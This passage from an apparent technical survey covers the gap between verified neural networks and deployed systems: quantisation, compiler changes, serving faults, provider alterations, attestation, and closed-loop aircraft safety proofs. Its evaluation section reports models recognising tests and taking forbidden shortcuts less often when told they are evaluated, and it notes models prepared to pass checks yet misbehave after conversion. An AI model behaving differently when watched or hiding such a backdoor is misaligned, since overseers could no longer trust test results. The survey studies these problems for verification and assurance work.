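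Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) that a trained network can be robust at one bit width but not at a larger one, and that a quantised network can be robust when the real-valued original is not, or the reverse. They encoded the integer network, including its exact rounding, as constraints on bit strings and checked them with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. On an MNIST classifier, methods for real-valued networks often gave wrong results for the quantised ones, either missing attacks or reporting attacks that did not work.

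In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that bit-exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. Most theorists believe this makes it harder than the problem for idealised networks, which is NP-complete. The paper's improvements made the solver up to a thousand times faster, but on networks that were still small by current standards.

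A developer can also keep the proof about the original network and bound the change that quantisation makes. QEBVerif, a tool by Zhang, Song and Sun (2023), computes such bounds for small networks. In the grain example, the five-bit version lowers the output at 0.6 by 0.005, which is within the margin of 0.03, but the four-bit version lowers it by 0.08, which exceeds the margin.

The evidence for language models comes almost entirely from benchmarks, and a benchmark average can hide changes that cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after compression. Even where accuracy was about the same, a substantial share of individual answers had changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Someone who tested the original model for a dangerous behaviour would want to know which answers had changed.

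### Compilation

A deep-learning compiler turns the network's graph into instructions for a particular chip. Much of the compiled code's speed comes from operator fusion, which merges consecutive operations so that the chip reads its memory less often. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show a compiler replacing ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but in double precision the original gives 0.30000000000000004 at x = 1. If the compiler computes the new constant as 0.3 − 0.1, it gets 0.19999999999999998, and the fused version gives 0.3.

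Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards that a compiler might meet:

- Under semantic equivalence, the original and compiled networks give identical output numbers for every input.
- Under decision equivalence, they give the same class for every input.
- Under observable decision equivalence, they give the same class for every input in a finite sample.

Three compilers, each tested on three image classifiers on both a CPU and a GPU, changed the output numbers in all 18 combinations, by about a millionth at most. The predicted classes still matched the original model's on 100 random test images in every combination. So the compilers met only the weakest standard, and 100 images is a small sample. If compilation changed the class of 3% of images, a random sample of 100 would still show no changes about one time in twenty.

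The researchers then compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, unmodified, with PyTorch's compiler. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted the pixels until the original model's two leading classes were nearly tied, and checked whether the compiled model chose a different class. Where it did, they replaced the least important pixel values with random ones for as long as the class still changed at least 80% of the time. In 31 of the 100 models, they found a pattern of pixel values that changed the class this often while the other values were random. In one of these models, 25,373 pixel values could vary at random.

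Those 31 models therefore lack decision equivalence, and not just at isolated images. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary photograph would change class, because the patterns were large and, like Murray's counterexamples, were all found by deliberate search.

The CompCert C compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code allows, so it would suit a small network written in C for an ordinary processor. For deep-learning compilers, Chen and colleagues describe a method that checks individual transformations in the MLIR compiler framework. The method handles a limited set of transformations and checks for logical errors, which do not include rounding differences caused by fusing operations. Chen and colleagues leave proofs about the numerical changes to future work.

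Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to pass checks before conversion and misbehave afterward, so a customer who did not train the model needs to check the converted version.

### Faults in a running service

The compiled network is only one part of a deployed language model system. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks a token, usually at random from among the most probable, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The operator also adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), tools, filters and a router, and may change any of them without releasing a new model.

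Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimised code, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong in August and September 2025.

One fault, which began on 5 August, made the router send some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window. This affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, after which the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so their follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

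Another problem came from a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so users who asked questions in English sometimes saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.

The remaining fault arose because the models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that should have identified the same most probable token then ran at different precisions, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been masking a second bug. A fast approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations.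 Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the routine and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since switched to an exact routine.

A proof about the theoretical network would have stayed valid despite these faults, so it would not have revealed them. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small test can also miss a fault by chance. If a router misdirects 0.8% of requests independently, there is a 45% chance that 100 test requests all reach the right server. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and committing to run them continuously on the production systems.

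In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse again while the programming interface and the inference layer beneath it were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the surrounding product:

- In March, the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.
- Later that month, it introduced a caching change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every turn afterwards, so the model kept losing its reasons for what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests.
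- In April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of these showed a 3% drop.

### The same weights in other batches and at other providers

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing is broken. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so a fixed function should always produce the same text from the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this 1,000 times with a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where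 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts then diverged further.

The texts differed because the GPU did the additions in different orders. A server processes requests in batches, the order of additions depends on the batch size, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In the notation of Szász and colleagues, other people's traffic is part of the environment E. When He and colleagues rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. A different inference engine (the software that schedules requests and runs the network) has its own routines, so its order of additions can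 differ too.

Commercial providers make larger changes. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and some quantise it or alter it in other ways to cut costs, possibly without telling customers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had released. Eleven endpoints had output distributions detectably different from those of the released weights. The differences may be harmless, but the results of a safety test on the released weights would not automatically apply to those eleven endpoints.

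### Tests and the product they stand for

Evidence about language models comes mostly from tests, which also have a representation gap. The tested model is a snapshot, often from before release and without the final prompts and filters. In one experiment, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. This setup can be the right choice for finding out what a model is capable of, but it differs from the system customers use.

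Unlike ordinary software, the model may also be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The function is then the same in both settings, but its inputs differ in a way that affects its behaviour. A network can behave well on every input that looks like an evaluation and badly on inputs that don't, and no number of recognisable tests would reveal this.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being evaluated. AISI published its latest findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

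A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing the effect on the model's actions, taken from an Anthropic system card (the developer's report on a model's testing). An investigator with access to the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to trust the audit's other results less, or by how much.

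The experiments that do measure an effect differ on its direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests models on a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

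At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Stating only that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate, but stating the evaluation's objective moved it substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect objectives. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what was being measured, so the two results may be compatible. If Hsu and Arnesen are right that the perceived objective is what matters, a tester can't just lower every score by a fixed amount, because a model that misjudges the objective may look worse than it is.

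One remedy is to make the test indistinguishable from real use. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI announced in June 2026. The company samples real conversations with deployed models and has the unreleased model answer in them. This removes many of the signs of an artificial test, but it can't include uses that people invent after the release.

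### Showing that the running model is the checked one

A customer may want evidence that a remote service runs the model a laboratory has checked. Several methods can provide this evidence, and they differ considerably in the resources they require and in what the customer must still take on trust.

**File hashes.** SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same number. If the laboratory publishes the hash of the checked file, anyone with a copy can confirm in seconds or minutes that it is identical to the original. But the customer can't see which file the server loaded. Quantising or compiling the model also produces a new file with a different hash, so someone must separately show that this file comes from the checked one and still has the property.

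Some processors and GPUs support hardware attestation using a secret signing key that they hold. The machine hashes the software it loads, which can include the weights, and signs the hashes. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and the hashes against published values. For Nvidia's H100, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown below 7% for typical language-model queries and close to zero for the largest models.

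Attestation then depends on the key staying secret. In October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from server processors by reading the traffic between processor and memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack also used the keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation. It requires physical access, which limits outsiders, but the server operator has that access and may be the party the customer wants to check.

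Attestation also identifies the software that is running without showing that it is correct. In August 2025, an attestation from one of Anthropic's servers could have accurately identified the program that contained the faulty sampling routine.

With **cryptographic proofs of inference**, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed network produces this output from this input. Checking the proof takes far less computation than running the network, and the customer needn't trust the hardware or the operator. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that it took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

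These proof systems work with whole numbers, so they prove statements about an integer version of the network. A provider that normally serves the model in floating point has to switch to that version, and someone must check the effects of this additional conversion. The customer also learns nothing about the system prompt or the sampler unless the provider includes them in the proof.

**Rerunning requests.** An auditor who has the weights can rerun a random sample of requests and compare the outputs. The outputs should match bit for bit if the software fixes the order of operations. Otherwise the auditor must allow small differences, and the worst-case error bounds in *TAO* can help set the tolerance. A provider could still make changes that keep the outputs within that tolerance. Each check takes about as much compute as the original request, so auditing one request in a thousand adds about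 0.1% to the total.

**Statistical comparison.** Customers without access to the provider's hardware can compare samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. Their distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a similarity score k, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character:

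MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are independent answers from the trusted copy, and b and b′ are independent answers from the service. Suppose every answer is a single word, the trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the service answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The squared distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08. It would be zero if the distributions were the same, but an estimate from real samples can differ from zero by chance, so the test checks whether the estimate is larger than chance would explain.

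With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or further training, 77% of the time. Any customer can afford to run it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a successor that requests only one token of output and compares the probabilities the service reports for it. The paper puts the cost at a thousandth of that of earlier methods. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, but it works only where a provider discloses those probabilities.

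Passing a statistical test is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a service differs from the checked model on one prompt in a million, a few hundred samples will almost certainly miss the difference. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the checked model. For a closed model, the customer has no trusted copy to compare with, so the test can show only that the service has changed since an earlier date.

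### Standards for implementing a model description

Aviation has long had rules for turning a design into working software, and they require developers to trace flight code back to written requirements. Developers can't do this for a trained weight. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft in 2025.

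Under the draft, the people who train the model also verify it and write a document called the machine learning model description. The implementers build software or hardware from this description and have to show that the result replicates it. Replication can be exact, preserving the full meaning of the description, or approximate, where the implementation may differ within a stated tolerance. In both cases, the implementers need an unambiguous description.

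ONNX is an obvious candidate for the format, but it lacks the necessary formal semantics. A working group in the ONNX community is developing a safety-related profile, a version of the format for systems where errors can endanger people. Cordeiro and colleagues called the group "still embryonic" in January 2025.

Approximate replication works well with proofs that leave a margin, as the proof about the original grain network did. If the tolerance is smaller than the margin, the proved property also holds for the implementation, without rerunning the verifier. But the tolerance has to hold for every input the proof covers. If the implementers establish it only by comparing outputs on test data, the combined argument is no stronger than those tests. Murray's error bounds would prove the tolerance for small fully connected networks in single precision.

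## From a property of the network to the safety of the aircraft it steers

A network that steers an aircraft runs again every second, and each output affects the aircraft's motion and therefore the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. Most proofs cover open-loop properties, which concern a single run of the network and leave out what its output does to the aircraft. The best-studied example is a set of small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. Verifiers have proved open-loop properties of these networks since 2017, but the aircraft they steer can still collide.

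### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and issues turn advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so results about them do not carry over to collision avoidance systems in service.

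Seven quantities describe the situation: the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

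*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that made these networks a test case for verifiers, checked ten properties. Most came from the engineers who had designed the collision avoidance software, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. Property 3 is the one that researchers quote most often. In words, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not advise clear of conflict. As a constraint, it covers these inputs:

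| Input | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder θ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (within 3.4° of straight ahead) |
| Relative heading of the intruder ψ | at least 3.10 radians (within 2.4° of the opposite heading) |
| Ownship speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The property requires at least one turn to score lower than "clear of conflict" whenever all five inputs lie in these ranges. It was meant for 42 of the 45 networks, and the verifier proved it for all 42.

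A failed proof sometimes meant that the property was wrong rather than the network. Property 2 requires that the "clear of conflict" advisory never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later accepted the behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A violation of property 8, by contrast, exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

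### Why correct advisories may not prevent a collision

The proof of Property 3 shows that the network advises a turn, but if the aircraft are level with each other, that turn comes too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. The aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 22 feet. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance below 500 feet at about the same altitude.

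An earlier warning would help, but proving that the network gives one would not prove that the aircraft avoid a collision. That depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Property 3 accepts any turn, so a network could satisfy it by advising left in one second and right in the next. Each advisory also selects the network that makes the next decision. After a weak left, for example, the system switches to the network trained for that previous advisory, but the proofs treat these networks separately.

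A complete argument needs all three lemmas in the chain from Cordeiro and colleagues. With f for the network, e and u for the code that translates its inputs and outputs, and s for the rest of the program, they are:

- Ξ(f), where the network property Ξ concerns the network alone.
- ∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e), where the solution property Φ concerns a network with its translation code.
- ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)), where the program property Ψ concerns the whole program.

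For ACAS Xu, Ψ would be that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. Property 3 is a candidate for Ξ, and of the three lemmas, the verifier proved only Ξ(f).

### A small car for which the whole chain holds

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) proves all three lemmas for a toy problem. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a changing wind pushes it sideways. A small network reads a position sensor and adjusts the car's sideways speed once per time step. The program property is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

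The solution property is a limit on the controller's output c. If the current reading x₁ and the previous reading x₀ are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, then c + 2x₁ − x₀ must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. It's not obvious why this odd expression keeps a car on a road, but the derivation is short. Without any correction or change of wind, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, so from positions p₀ and p₁ it would go to 2p₁ − p₀. The controller adds c and the wind adds its shift d. Writing each position as a reading minus a sensor error (e₀ or e₁) gives the next position:

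p₂ = (c + 2x₁ − x₀) + d − 2e₁ + e₀

The bracket contributes less than 1.25, the wind at most 1, and the sensor errors at most 0.5 and 0.25. The total is less than 3, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies to every later step. The proof has no slack, and it fails with a sensor error of 0.3 metres because the bound rises to 3.15.

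The embedding gap appears in the link between Ξ and Φ, because the car's network does not work in metres. The translation code adds 4 to each reading and divides the result by 8, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Someone who typed 3.25 into the verifier would be asking about a car 22 metres from the centre of the road. The Vehicle tool lets the user write the property once, in metres, and translates it into questions for a verifier. Daggitt and colleagues proved that this translation is correct.

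Translation is harder when a quantity has only a few possible values. For a yes/no input, a verifier that considers the whole interval from 0 to 1 may report a failure at a value that the program can never produce. The user can restrict the input to exactly 0 or 1, but each restriction can double the number of cases, so 20 yes/no inputs can produce about a million cases. ACAS Xu avoids this problem for the previous advisory by using a separate network for each of the advisory's five values.

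The proof for the car assumes exact real arithmetic and a simple model of motion in discrete steps. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, but they believe this is the first modular proof of a complete program of this kind to combine a network verifier with a proof assistant.

### Searching backwards from a collision

For ACAS Xu, nobody had a solution property for the middle of the chain. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the program property directly, namely that the aircraft never collide.

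The setup makes the task as easy as it reasonably can. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship also keeps its speed constant, and it follows each advisory exactly and immediately. The sensors are perfect. A collision under these conditions is much more informative than a proof of safety would be, because bad luck and bad sensors can't explain it. A proof would be little evidence of safety in real flights, where sensors are noisy, responses are slow and intruders turn.

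They also added a step that rounds the situation before each run of the network: positions to cells of 500 feet, speeds to bands of 100 feet per second, and headings to bands of 1.5 degrees. Every situation in a cell then gives the network the same input, so a single run determines the advisory for the whole cell. The search itself went backwards:

1. Bak and Tran took every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude and divided these into cells. There were 4 cells for position, 11 for ownship speed, 12 for intruder speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for vertical movement (none, or closing). Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 starting partitions.
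2. For each partition, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The calculation is exact, because the speed and the rate of turn do not change within a second.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept only the ones in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier situation remained, that partition was safe. If the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the search had found a complete path from outside the system's range to a collision.

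A path found this way belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they would halve the cell sizes and search again. They proved that this process ends either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a real collision in the original one.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying with the original networks also produced collisions. The verifier had proved property 3 for these same networks, so that property cannot imply the absence of collisions.

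In one case the intruder approaches at 1,113 feet per second while the ownship flies at 140. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this but would probably require retraining the networks.

The tail-chase case is worse because the system steers the ownship into a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114 feet per second. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would come no closer than about 4,300 feet if neither turned. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn, and it keeps the ownship turning right until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

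Another collision seems to come from the embedding gap. The direction of an intruder directly behind the ownship can be written as −180 or +180 degrees, so a small movement across that point makes the network's input jump from one end of its range to the other. Late in this 159-second encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the input made such a jump. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

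### What 1.5 million simulations missed

The networks' developers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres. The probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 10,000. Simulations of this kind are used to compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure even if it causes some collisions, as long as it prevents more. A regulator may accept that requirement, but it is different from requiring that the system never steer an aircraft into danger.

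To compare simulation with their search, Bak and Tran ran their own simulations from random starting situations under the ideal assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude, and 100 more batches for aircraft that were losing their vertical separation.

| | Same altitude | Losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
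| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At the rate in the right-hand column, a single batch of 1.5 million simulations would have about a 93% chance of finding no collision. The simulated collisions were also misleading about the danger. Nearly all involved a very fast intruder and a very slow ownship. In the same-altitude collisions, no intruder flew slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. Someone who relied on the simulations might have concluded that a minimum ownship speed of 500 feet per second would solve the problem.

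### A safety proof for a system that rounds its inputs

Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range of speeds. No path led to a collision when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. The proof needed finer cells (250 feet and 50 feet per second), covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The ownship's range could not extend much below 1,000 feet per second, because they found the collision at 964.

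This proof covers only the system with the rounding step. The original system could still be unsafe, since its network may give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell. To rely on the proof, an operator would have to change the aircraft's system to match it, by installing the same rounding step with the same cells.

This is a reasonable way to close the gap, and it has other benefits. The rounded system has a finite number of possible inputs, so engineers can test them all on the actual flight software. Rounding inside the network, which undermined the certificates in earlier examples, then no longer matters. The method also works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few input variables. It usually reduces performance slightly. Bak and Tran also remark that a network behind a rounding step behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace.

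Even if the aircraft did the rounding, the analysis would still rely on the ideal assumptions and on a shortcut in its definition of a collision. It checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At these speeds, two aircraft flying head-on can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

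### Deriving the network's property from the physics

The engineers wrote property 3 because it seemed a sensible requirement for a network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead prove what any safe controller has to do, then derive the network's property from that proof.

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that act on physical processes, with the physics written as differential equations. Researchers use it to prove that a control envelope is safe. An envelope defines which actions are allowed in each situation, without choosing between them. Teuber and colleagues illustrate the method with a car following another car that drives at constant speed on a straight road. Let p be the gap, w the speed at which the gap is closing, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between two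 decisions.

Full braking removes the closing speed w over a distance of w²/2B. The situation is therefore recoverable as long as p is positive and at least w²/2B. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed only if the gap will still be long enough at the next decision:

p − wT > w²/2B

In the paper's example, B is 100 and T is 0.1. At a closing speed of 40, the braking distance is 8 and the car covers 4 before its next decision. If the gap is more than 12, the car may hold its speed. Otherwise it has to brake. A similar condition covers other accelerations. A proof in the logic shows that a controller that stays within the envelope never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts.

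What remains is a property of the network alone: for every recoverable situation, the network chooses an action that the envelope allows. A network verifier can check this without simulating any motion, because the proof about the envelope has already dealt with the motion. So this is an open-loop property that does imply closed-loop safety, and the envelope plays the part of Φ in the chain of lemmas. (Engineers can also check the same formula while the system runs, as a monitor.)

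The w² term makes the property nonlinear, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that splits the property into linear pieces, passes these to an existing verifier, and checks each reported counterexample against the exact formula. The tool has to keep the number of cases small. For one aircraft network, a naive expansion could have produced 39 trillion cases, but the tool needed about 19,000.

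The larger of the two networks trained for the car, with 256 neurons, chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. The tool lists all the unsafe regions, so Teuber and colleagues trained the network further on situations from those regions. After two rounds, it was safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where they would rely on an emergency brake. The proof took 124 seconds to compute and covers any length of driving time. Of four competing tools that simulate the control loop forward in time, only one proved any safety, and only for a tenth of a second in 0.009% of the situations.

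Another network was trained to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps in testing without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions matter only in particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

The vertical collision avoidance system is a sister system to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for it. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory, for intruders in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six had between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the pilot has just followed an advisory to climb when the network advises a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows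 six seconds later. Even the two networks that passed had counterexamples for intruders that were climbing or descending.

Having two safe networks out of eight does not make the system safe, because control passes to another network whenever the advisory changes. The proof also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", as the earlier work on the envelope did, so it does not cover a network that wrongly gives that advisory. It also relies on the envelope's model of the aircraft, in which the pilot accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter or a third of the acceleration of gravity, depending on the advisory. In the car example, the corresponding assumptions are that the car in front never brakes and that the brakes always deliver B. Both proofs also assume exact arithmetic and perfect sensors.

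These assumptions are at least written down, in units that an aviation or braking engineer can check. That is the main advantage over property 3, whose connection to safety was a matter of judgement. However, the method needs a known envelope, and so far it handles only small networks; the largest that Teuber and colleagues have verified had 270 neurons.

### When the network steers by camera

The networks in these examples receive a few numbers, each with a clear meaning, but a network that steers by camera receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write down the precondition. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) considers TaxiNet, in which an aircraft taxis along a runway by camera. The precondition would have to define all the images that look like a runway.

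The paper replaces the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers that represent everything else that varies between images. It outputs an image of the runway like one the camera might take from that position. Connecting the generator to the controller produces one larger network that maps the four numbers to a steering decision, with the image as a layer in the middle.

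A verifier can handle four inputs. For a small range of positions and headings, it bounds the controller's response over all values of the other two inputs. The equations of motion then show where the aircraft can be at the next step. Repeating this for all positions and headings gives a closed-loop result about whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

The result holds for an aircraft that sees generated images. It carries over to a real aircraft only if, for each position and heading, the generator can produce every image the camera might take, or one that leads to the same steering. The generator may be unable to produce images with rain on the lens, a long shadow or fresh paint, and the proof then does not apply to them. Widening the range of the extra numbers might cover more real images, but it can also add unrealistic ones on which the controller may fail.

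The stand-in was also simplified. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the earlier analysis shrank colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 × 16, from 216,000 numbers to 128. The researchers first trained a larger generator, then replaced it with a smaller network trained to imitate it, because the verifier could not easily analyse the original. The proof therefore covers the smaller network, which approximates a generator that in turn approximates a camera.

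An engineer can make the real system shrink its images to 8 × 16, just as an operator of ACAS Xu could make the aircraft round its inputs, but nobody can make the runway look like the generator's output. The only evidence that the generated images resemble real ones comes from testing, by comparing the two.

Another approach is to leave images out of the proof and treat the camera and its network together as one imperfect sensor. This would work with the toy car proof, which only requires a position reading that is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. Daggitt and colleagues note that computer vision lacks clear criteria of correctness, and they point to statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors as a complement to their own method. But an error limit estimated from sample images can't guarantee that the reading is never off by more than 0.25 metres, because it holds only with some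 probability and for conditions like those in the sample.

Even when each reading is very likely to be within the limit, the chance of an error over a whole trip can be high. If 99.9% of readings are within the limit and errors are independent, then at ten readings a second, the chance of at least one reading outside the limit within a minute is about 45%. One such reading may do no harm, but the proof no longer covers what happens next. Real errors are not independent, because fog that spoils one image usually spoils the next.

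## Certified robustness compared with human judgement

The set of all images of cats or handwritten threes is as hard to define as the set of all images of a runway, so verification of image classifiers usually checks only local robustness around labelled examples. This property stands in for the requirement that the classifier agree with people about slightly altered images. In one experiment, a classifier with a correct robustness proof disagreed with people on 88% of a set of altered digits, largely because it kept its original answer when the alteration had changed the digit.

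### Pixel distance and human labels

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier f is locally robust at x with radius ε if, for every image x′,

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

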